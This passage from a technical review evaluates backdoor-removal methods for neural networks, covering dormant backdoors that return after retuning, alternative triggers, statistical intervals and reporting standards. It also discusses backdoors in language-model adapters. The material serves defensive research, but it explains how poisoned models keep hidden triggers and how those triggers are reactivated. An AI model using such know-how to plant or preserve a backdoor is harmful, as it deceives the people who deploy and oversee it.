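To find out how easily the target label returns, Zhu and colleagues searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work on the treated model. They used the same change for all images and limited it to 5% of the full range at each pixel. They ran one version of the search with full access to the model's weights and another using only the scores the model returned for submitted images.

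On CIFAR-10, the original trigger's average ASR across the treated models was 17.0%. The modified trigger reached 93.9% with full access and 59.9% with queries alone. The paper's claim that backdoors lie dormant in treated models rests on these figures, but the results of the same search on clean models make them less conclusive. The table gives average ASRs in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Clean, full access | Treated, full access | Clean, queries only | Treated, queries only |
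|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |

In the first row, the search raised the treated models' ASR by 77 points, but the excess over the clean model was only 8.9 points with full access and 3.0 with queries alone. The evidence is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the excess was 31.3 and 26.8 points, respectively. Zhu and colleagues conclude that treated models are significantly more vulnerable than clean ones. That holds on average, but the difference varies greatly by dataset.

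The averages for treated models also include models whose backdoor was never removed. One of the six methods, Neural Cleanse, left ASR at 97% or more for four of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks. The results for SAU, which trains the model against adversarial examples, are more informative because it did suppress the original trigger, reducing average ASR to 2.1%. With the modified trigger, an attacker with full access to the SAU-treated models reached an ASR of 91.5%, compared with 85.0% on a clean model that was never poisoned. An attacker who could only query the models reached 43.2%, compared with 57.0% on the clean model.

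The result also depends on the permitted size of the change. Zhu and colleagues found that ASR approached 100% on every treated model once the limit was large enough. A probe that always succeeds can't distinguish between models, so the evaluator should choose a limit at which the clean model's ASR is still low, and report results at several limits.

Some later papers on removal use this kind of test. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports it for three removal methods on the traffic-sign dataset, using a query-based search. With the paper's own method, ASR stayed below 50% in half of the scenarios. The clean model in the table reached 50.87% on the same dataset with queries alone, so if the two searches were about equally strong, many of the models treated with this method may have been no worse than clean ones.

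The same paper also measures how many of the altered images still get their true label, and the three methods hardly differed on this measure. SAU prevented the target label most often, but many of the images it protected got another wrong label instead. For a driver, a stop sign classified as a warning sign may be little better than one classified as a speed limit.

### The retuning test

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how readily the backdoor returns when the treated model is trained slightly further. They mixed a handful of triggered images, labelled with the target class, into about 1,000 ordinary ones and trained each model on them for five passes. These few examples should be enough to restore the backdoor in a model that still has most of it, but not to teach the rule to a clean model, which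 has to learn it from nothing.

They ran the test on two controls, a clean model and a poisoned model treated with what they call exact purification. In exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their true labels. The table shows ASR after retuning on CIFAR-10. Before retuning, ASR was below 6% in every case.

| Model | Patch (%) | Blended noise (%) | Trigger computed for each image (%) | Clean-label attack (%) |
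|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| ANP (pruning) | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| I-BAU (adversarial unlearning) | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| FST (reset final layer, fine-tuning) | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructed trigger) | 100 | 99.8 | 68.57 | 99.97 |

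This is much stronger evidence than the search for a modified trigger on the same dataset. Across the five removal methods, the smallest excess ASR is 46.8 points, for pruning against the blended noise. The results for exact purification matter just as much, because that model also began as a poisoned one, so the test isn't merely detecting that a model was once poisoned.

The contrast is weaker in some of the paper's other experiments. With a larger network, ResNet-50, the patch's ASR after I-BAU and retuning was 17.94%, compared with 4.10% for the clean model. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, the model pruned to remove the blended backdoor had an ASR of 0.82% after retuning, below the clean model's 2.77%, so by this test the pruning had worked. A removal method's result therefore applies only to the network, trigger and poisoning rate tested.

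The evaluator has to check that the amount of retuning is small enough that a clean model wouldn't learn the backdoor from it. Min and colleagues justify the test by writing that a clean model can't learn a backdoor this way, but they warn in their appendix that using ten patch images on CIFAR-10, instead of the five they used, would significantly increase the clean model's ASR.

Fu and Gao (2026) show in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* that the contrast can disappear quickly. They studied backdoors in language-model adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. They retrained several models on five triggered examples and measured ASR after each pass, mostly on 12 test prompts.

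| Starting model | After 1 pass (%) | After 2 passes (%) | After 3 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, treated by removing one direction from the weights | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean base model | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned, treated by removing six directions on both sides of the adapter | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Base model with an adapter trained only on harmless examples | 0 | 41.7 | 100 |

The difference between the first three models was as large as it could be after the first pass, but an evaluator who measured only after the second would have seen none. Evaluators should therefore plot ASR against the amount of retuning for the treated and clean models together. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) plots such curves, using between 10 and 500 poisoned examples, and finds that pruned models regain a high ASR with as few as 50. But the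 curves cover only treated models and an untreated one, so they don't show how many examples a clean model would need.

In the last row of the table, the adapter trained on harmless examples resisted the backdoor for longer than the base model did, although neither had contained one before. Resistance to retuning therefore depends on other training too, so a removal method that includes a lot of fine-tuning might slow the backdoor's return without erasing it. A clean model that has gone through the same removal process would be a fairer control than an untouched one.

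Fu and Gao also found that the backdoor returned more slowly when less of the trigger's effect remained inside the model. They removed this effect in six rounds and retuned the model after each. As the remaining effect fell from 58% to 12% of its original size, ASR after one pass of retuning was 100% in the first two rounds, then 75%, 41.7%, 8.3% and 0%. ASR before retuning could not have shown this progress, because it was already zero after the first round.

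### Why some treated models relapse

Min and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' weights. They made a series of mixtures of the poisoned model and each treated model:

mixed weights = (1 − m) × poisoned weights + m × treated weights

The mixture is the treated model at m = 1 and the poisoned model at m = 0. With ordinary removal methods, ASR was already above 20% when the poisoned model made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, ASR stayed at or below about 2% until the poisoned model's share passed 80%. They conclude that ordinary methods leave the treated model so close to the poisoned one that a few training steps are enough to restore the backdoor.

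They used this finding to design a removal method, path-aware minimization, that pushes the model further away. After retuning, its CIFAR-10 models had ASRs between 2.69% and 8.31% in the setting of the first table above, close to the clean model's results. The match was worse in other settings. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, the trigger computed for each image reached an ASR of 14.26%, compared with 2.72% for the clean model. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) accepts that backdoor features survive in supposedly purified models, but points out that path-aware minimization must first reconstruct the trigger, and that the tool it uses for this handles some kinds of attack badly.

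An outsider usually can't retrain someone else's model, so Min and colleagues also looked for changes to the input that would imitate the effect of retuning. Their first version worked on clean models as well as treated ones, so they added a penalty for changes that affected the exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. With the penalty, clean models rarely assigned the target label to the altered triggered images, while ASR on treated models rose by 66 points on average.

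The penalty improves the probe but makes the control less independent, because the search now excludes any change that works on a model resembling the clean one. Two classifiers that differ for any reason might respond differently to some specially chosen change. A useful check would be to reverse the search and look for changes that fool the clean model but not the treated one. If those were just as easy to find, the contrast between the models would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

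### Alternative triggers and the backdoor direction

A backdoor may also respond to patterns that look nothing like the original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) calls these patterns alternative triggers and argues that a removal method aimed at one known trigger leaves the others working.

Abad and colleagues begin by estimating the backdoor direction, which is the direction of the average shift that the original trigger causes in the model's internal features (the numbers from which the final layer chooses a label). Karayalçin and colleagues edited almost the same average shift out of their models. To check the direction, Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images without the trigger along it. The model's average probability for the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to nearly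 100% at the full distance.

They then searched for a faint change to each image that would produce the target label and move the features in the backdoor direction. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 models treated with two removal methods. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to match a clean model's internal attention maps.

| Original trigger | Its ASR after BAN (%) | Alternative triggers after BAN (%) | Its ASR after NAD (%) | Alternative triggers after NAD (%) |
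|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Slight warping | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Blended picture | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| Computed for each image | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after removal, but none of these eight results exceeds 90%. Most of the original triggers had probably stopped working, because the clean models also scored about 10% on CIFAR-10, as expected if the test set includes the target class.

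It is much less certain whether the alternative triggers use the old backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original trigger, and don't report results for their search on a clean model. Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the search might often produce the target label even without a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues searched for a single change that worked on all images, which is harder than finding a separate change for each image, and still got the target label from a clean CIFAR-10 model 85% of the time.

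The paper's own results give a reason for doubt. Abad and colleagues also ran an ordinary adversarial search, which aimed only for the target label and ignored the backdoor direction. I compared the published figures for both searches on untreated ResNet-18 models, with the same limit on the size of the change. The ordinary search achieved at least as high an ASR in all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, so steering the search along the backdoor direction gave no advantage on that measure.

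Abad and colleagues reply that the direction is meant to confirm which mechanism a successful change uses, and their search does produce features better aligned with it. But the direction also points towards the target label, since moving along it is enough to produce that label. If the target label is "dog", any change that makes the model classify a picture of a cat as a dog would probably move the features partly the same way. The evaluator could test this by computing a second direction, from the features of ordinary images to those of genuine target-class images. Alignment with the backdoor direction would be good evidence that the change uses the backdoor only if it were clearly stronger than alignment with the second direction.

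Earlier work shows that alternative triggers can pass the clean-model test when the search is more restricted. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, people with basic knowledge of machine learning inspected poisoned and clean classifiers and made patches from suspicious patterns. Their patches had an average ASR of 97% on the poisoned classifiers and 6% on the clean ones. Each patch had to work on many images, as a real trigger does, and people can rarely find such a weakness in a clean model by eye. No one had tried to remove the backdoors from these classifiers, so the experiment shows that a backdoor can have many triggers, but not that the others survive when a defender removes one. Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence, still to be found, would be a single pattern that works across images and models.

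### What counts as removal

Researchers disagree about whether a removal method has succeeded once the known trigger no longer works and the model still does its ordinary job, or only once the mechanism inside the model is gone. Zhu and colleagues say the first standard gives a false sense of security, Min and colleagues call it superficial, and Abad and colleagues say a defence has to target the backdoor's region of the feature space.

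The first standard is reasonable when the attacker can only present the trigger they planted, like someone with a yellow sticker and no access to a car's software. The original trigger's ASR then measures the risk directly, and it is easy to measure and compare between papers. The standard is too weak once the attacker can send the model thousands of images and adjust the trigger in response. The right measure is then the modified trigger's ASR with a realistic number of queries, compared with a clean model's ASR.

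The second standard matters more when other people will train the model further. The retuning results suggest that a handful of poisoned images left in a user's dataset could restore a dormant backdoor almost completely but would hardly affect a clean model. An attacker who controls the later training, however, can plant a new backdoor; the clean language model acquired one after two passes. Dormancy therefore adds most to the risk when later exposure to poisoned data is small or accidental.

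The second standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe erasure directly, and the probes can give conflicting results. Exact purification gave models that were about as hard to retune as clean ones, which suggests that it erased the backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested nearly the same treatment, fine-tuning on triggered images with their true labels, and found that alternative triggers often remained highly effective. The treatment may erase the response to the original trigger but leave a wider mechanism that retuning on that trigger doesn't reveal. It's also possible that the alternative triggers are ordinary adversarial examples and no backdoor is left. Running the same trigger search on a clean model would help a lot in deciding between these explanations.

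A claim that a backdoor has been removed should state which test supports it. "The original trigger's attack success rate is 1%" and "the backdoor returns no faster than a clean model learns it" are both testable, but the second is much stronger and requires a clean model for comparison.

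## Sample sizes, repeated runs and a complete worked evaluation

An ASR of 1% could come from one image in 100 or from 18 in 1,800. The larger sample is much better evidence that the true rate is low, but a table that prints only "1%" doesn't show which sample was used. Each rate is an estimate from a limited number of test inputs, and usually from a single trained model. The evaluator has to treat these two sources of uncertainty separately, because testing more images doesn't show how the rate would change if the model were retrained.

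### Intervals for a single rate

If k of n eligible inputs get the target label, the measured rate is p = k/n. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This works for middling rates but fails near 0% and 100%, where most backdoor results lie. For 0 activations in 60 inputs, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator had proved that the backdoor never activates. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96:

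limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

One image in 100 gives an interval from 0.2% to 5.4%, and 18 in 1,800 gives 0.6% to 1.6%. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many inputs. The formula assumes that the inputs are independent, so ten nearly identical photographs of one stop sign count for little more than one.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) criticised the small samples in earlier work on poisoning. The original tests of two attacks used only 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pre-trained models, and success depended strongly on the pair of classes chosen. With 30 trials, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 67%, which does not include variation between models or classes.

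### What zero activations rule out

If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no activations in n independent inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is above 30

Zero activations in 1,800 images therefore rule out rates above about 0.17%, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 inputs with no activations. By symmetry, 60 successes in 60 inputs show only that the true rate is probably above 95%.

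Small text experiments often use far fewer samples than this. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a classifier meant to catch prompts that try to hijack a chatbot. The test set had 60 eligible prompts, so an ASR of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Fu and Gao mostly used 12 prompts in the retuning experiments in the previous section, for which the exact formula gives an upper limit of 22%.

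### A paired test for the same inputs

Separate intervals for the rates with and without the trigger ignore the fact that both rates come from the same inputs. McNemar's test uses the pairs. Let b be the number of inputs that get the target label only with the trigger, and c the number that get it only without the trigger. Inputs whose result is the same both times don't affect the test statistic:

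statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the trigger had no overall effect, b and c would differ only by chance, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. In the earlier invented table of label changes, 405 inputs moved to the target label and 15 moved away from it. The statistic is 390² ÷ 420, or about 362, so chance is not a credible explanation for the difference.

The approximation is less reliable when b + c is small. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and preferred the mid-p version to the usual exact test, which is too conservative. The mid-p version calculates the exact probability but counts only half the probability of the observed result. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI models, describes McNemar's test as a way to compare two classifiers on one dataset.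 An evaluator can use it to compare the poisoned and clean models on the same triggered images.

The test shows whether there is an effect, but not how large it is. With enough images, even a trivial effect will pass. The size of the effect is (b − c)/n, and its approximate 95% interval is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

### Several poisoned and several clean models

Two training runs with the same settings can produce different models, because the starting weights, the order of the examples and the choice of examples to poison are usually random. A number called the seed controls all three. The seed hardly matters for some attacks, but for others it determines whether the backdoor works.

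Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained models on CIFAR-10 with five seeds for each of four attacks. ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for three of the attacks, but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for the warping trigger from *WaNet*. Their main experiments trained each configuration once and reported an ASR of 98.5% for the WaNet configuration, so readers could not tell from that result that another run might give a much weaker backdoor.

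*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports the same instability in 11 runs of the *WaNet* attack. Eight models had ASRs between 93.8% and 98.8%, while the other three had 36.9%, 64.1% and 75.1%. Clean accuracy was normal in those three, so only testing the trigger revealed the problem. The paper concludes that a single run has a more than one in four chance of producing such a model. That matches the rate in these runs, but the 95% Wilson interval for three out of 11 is about 10% to 57%.

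Results for weak attacks can vary even more between runs. In Lelle's study, three runs at one poisoning level had an average ASR of 68.9% and a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Sampling 60 prompts would produce a standard error of only about 6 points, so most of the spread probably came from differences in training.

To allow for this variation, the evaluator calculates an interval from the results of whole runs. If m models have an average rate A and a sample standard deviation s:

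interval for the average = A ± t × s/√m

The multiplier t is 4.30 for three models, 2.78 for five and 2.23 for 11. With three models as variable as those above, the interval extends more than 50 points either way.

The evaluation also needs several clean models, since the trigger may push some towards the target label more than others. Lelle set a detection threshold just high enough that none of four clean models was flagged, and warns that four is a small control group. A fifth clean model produced by the same process would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four.

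Xu and colleagues paired each poisoned model with a control that had the same settings and seed. This keeps the comparison fair, but they found that it didn't narrow the intervals, because small differences in the data still lead to different trained models. Matched seeds therefore can't replace additional runs.

### A complete worked evaluation

All figures in this evaluation are invented. The evaluator has 2,000 test images in ten equal classes. Excluding the 200 images in the target class leaves 1,800 eligible images. The trigger is a small yellow square, and the near-miss trigger is an orange square of the same size in the same place. The evaluator trains one poisoned model and one clean model, tests them, fine-tunes both on the same clean data and tests them again.

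| Model | Added to the image | Images given the target label | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Trigger | 1,746 | 97.0% | 96.1% to 97.7% |
| Poisoned | Nothing | 9 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Poisoned | Near-miss trigger | 90 | 5.0% | 4.1% to 6.1% |
| Clean | Trigger | 18 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Clean | Nothing | 9 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Poisoned, fine-tuned | Trigger | 540 | 30.0% | 27.9% to 32.2% |
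| Clean, fine-tuned | Trigger | 18 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

**The trigger's effect on the poisoned model.** The trigger raises the rate by 97.0 − 0.5 = 96.5 points. It moved at least 1,737 images to the target label, since only nine had that label without it. Adding the square therefore changes this model's answer on nearly every eligible image. This comparison alone doesn't show that the square's appearance matters, or that poisoning is responsible.

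ASRD, the backdoored model's ASR on triggered images minus the clean model's, is 97.0 − 1.0 = 96.0 points, give or take about 0.9. Damage to the image or a weakness shared by both models can therefore explain very little of the backdoored model's ASR. If the models' training differed only in the poisoned examples, the evaluator can attribute almost all of that ASR to the poisoning.

The clean model's rate rises by 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 points when the trigger appears, so the difference between the two trigger effects is 96.5 − 0.5 = 96.0 points. This equals ASRD because both models have the same rate without the trigger. The data show no sign that poisoning made the model favour the target label on ordinary images, and they rule out a bias of more than about half a point. Ordinary mistakes would also produce a rate of 0.5% in a ten-class model with 95.5% accuracy, if they were spread evenly across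 the wrong labels.

**The clean model's small response.** The clean model labelled 18 images as the target with the trigger and 9 without it. Those totals alone aren't enough to tell whether the half-point rise is real. If all 9 images are among the 18, then b = 9 and c = 0, and the mid-p value is 0.002, which is strong evidence of a small effect. If the two groups don't overlap, then b = 18 and c = 9, and the mid-p value is 0.087, so the rise could easily be chance. The saved label for each image shows how much the groups overlap.

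The classifier assigns the target label to 5.0% of images with the near-miss trigger, an orange square, compared with 97.0% of images with the yellow square. The backdoor therefore responds much more strongly to yellow than to orange, although the orange square still produces the target label ten times as often as an unaltered image does. These results don't show how the backdoor responds to yellow circles or larger squares. The evaluator still needs the clean model's rate for the orange square before attributing the rise from 0.5% to 5.0% to poisoning.

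**Persistence.** The retained fraction, which compares the gap between the models after fine-tuning with the gap before it, is:

(30.0 − 1.0) ÷ (97.0 − 1.0) = 29 ÷ 96 = 0.30

Its interval is roughly 0.28 to 0.32. The evaluator can say that about 30% of the measured effect survived fine-tuning with these data, this learning rate and this number of steps. The other 70% may be dormant, so the evaluator can't conclude that fine-tuning erased it. The evaluator also needs both models' clean accuracy and their rates without the trigger after fine-tuning.

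So far, these conclusions apply to one pair of models. Suppose the evaluator trains four more poisoned models, and the five ASRs are 97.0%, 98.2%, 96.1%, 64.0% and 97.7%. The average is 90.6%. Treating the results as 9,000 independent images would give an interval of only ±0.6 points, because it ignores the variation between models. The interval based on the five runs is ±18.5 points, and its upper end passes 100% because the formula doesn't suit data with one very low value. Since neither interval describes the results well, the evaluator should publish all five ASRs and say that four runs produced a strong backdoor and one produced a weaker one. The evaluator should also calculate the retained fraction for each run, since a backdoor that started at 64% may respond differently to fine-tuning.

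### Result patterns and their likely readings

| Result | Likely reading | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| High ASR with the trigger in the poisoned model only, and low rates without it | A backdoor that depends on the trigger | Near-miss triggers and an inert pattern |
| High ASR with the trigger in both models | The trigger fools any model, damages the input or changes its true label | Both models' rates without the trigger, and human labels for triggered inputs |
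| High rates with and without the trigger in the poisoned model | A general bias towards the target label | The rate for each true class |
| High ASR with near-miss triggers as well | The model learned part of the trigger or a wider family of patterns | Each part of the trigger separately, in both models |
| Low average ASR, but a high rate in one class | A backdoor limited to a source class | Source and non-source rates |
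| High ASR in some training runs and low in others | The attack doesn't reliably produce a backdoor | More runs, with every result published |
| ASR and clean accuracy both fall after treatment | The treatment damaged the model | The same treatment on a clean model |
| ASR is low after treatment but returns faster than a clean model learns the backdoor | A dormant backdoor | Retuning with different numbers of triggered examples |
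| ASR is low in the released model but high after compression or fine-tuning | The user's change activated the backdoor | A clean model put through the same change |
| Low rates everywhere | The attack failed, or the test added the trigger wrongly | The triggered images themselves |

These interpretations are provisional, and two can apply at once. For example, a trigger may make clean models misclassify inputs half the time and still activate a backdoor in another model.

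### How published evaluations measure up

Researchers have tried to set common standards for several years. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) released *TrojanZoo*, a platform for image models that came to include eight attacks, 14 defences, six measures of attacks and ten of defences. They argued that ASR and the loss of clean accuracy were not enough, because they don't show how far an attack can trade one for the other. They also noted that earlier papers had tested attacks on different datasets and networks, with triggers of different shapes and sizes, so the results could not be compared directly.

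OpenBackdoor is a similar toolkit for text, with 12 attacks and five defences. Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced it in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) and recommended measuring whether a triggered sentence keeps its original meaning. For attacks on general-purpose language models, they averaged five runs because the results varied so much.

Their experiments also show why an ASR of 0% can be an unfair target for a defence. They trained film review models after removing every poisoned example, which is the best any method for filtering training data could do. ASR was still 12.28% for an inserted word, 15.35% for an inserted sentence, 29.02% for a writing style and 32.46% for a sentence structure. Their own filter left an ASR of 45.61% for the sentence structure, about 13 points more than perfect filtering.

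*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, November 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The choice of dataset matters because most of the defences that the reviewers tested on ImageNet-1K either left a high ASR or destroyed the model's accuracy. They used each defence's default settings, so some might have done better with tuning.

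Only about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy. In ten repeated trials of one attack, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. Abad, Krček and colleagues recommend repeating runs, reporting the spread and testing each defence on a model with no backdoor. Their own main results mostly come from single runs, presumably because the experiments took more than 170 days of computing. Repeating a few important comparisons is more realistic than repeating everything.

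Without a clean control, researchers can wrongly credit a defence with improving a model. Xu and colleagues recently found that three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark for attacks and defences, used a training schedule that never reduced the learning rate. The resulting models were less accurate than they should have been, so defences that involved further training seemed to improve them.

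Xu and colleagues then applied the defences to nearly clean controls, which had only ten poisoned images because the benchmark doesn't accept zero. Three defences raised the controls' accuracy by 1.84 points on average with the faulty *WaNet* schedule, but lowered it by 0.78 points with a corrected one. The apparent benefit came from finishing the training, not from removing a backdoor. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two based a claim of no lost accuracy mainly on such results.

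Average accuracy can also hide serious damage. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, treated a poisoned model with 100 classes. ASR fell to 0.05% and clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy in each of three repeated runs. That class has only 100 test images, and choosing the worst of 100 classes exaggerates the loss somewhat. Even so, the model classified about 25 fewer images correctly in that class, which is too large a loss to leave out of a report.

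### What a report should state

- The trigger, its size and position, the target label, and the rule for choosing eligible inputs.
- The number of eligible inputs and the count behind every rate, with intervals.
- The target-label rates of the poisoned and clean models, with and without the trigger, plus the number of inputs that changed label in each direction.
- Every near-miss trigger, with its rate in both models.
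- Clean accuracy overall and for each class, before and after any treatment.
- The exact fine-tuning, compression or removal method, and the results of applying it to both models.
- The number of poisoned and clean models, what differed between runs, and the result of every run, including failed attacks.
- Any run, class or near-miss trigger that the evaluator added or dropped after seeing the results.
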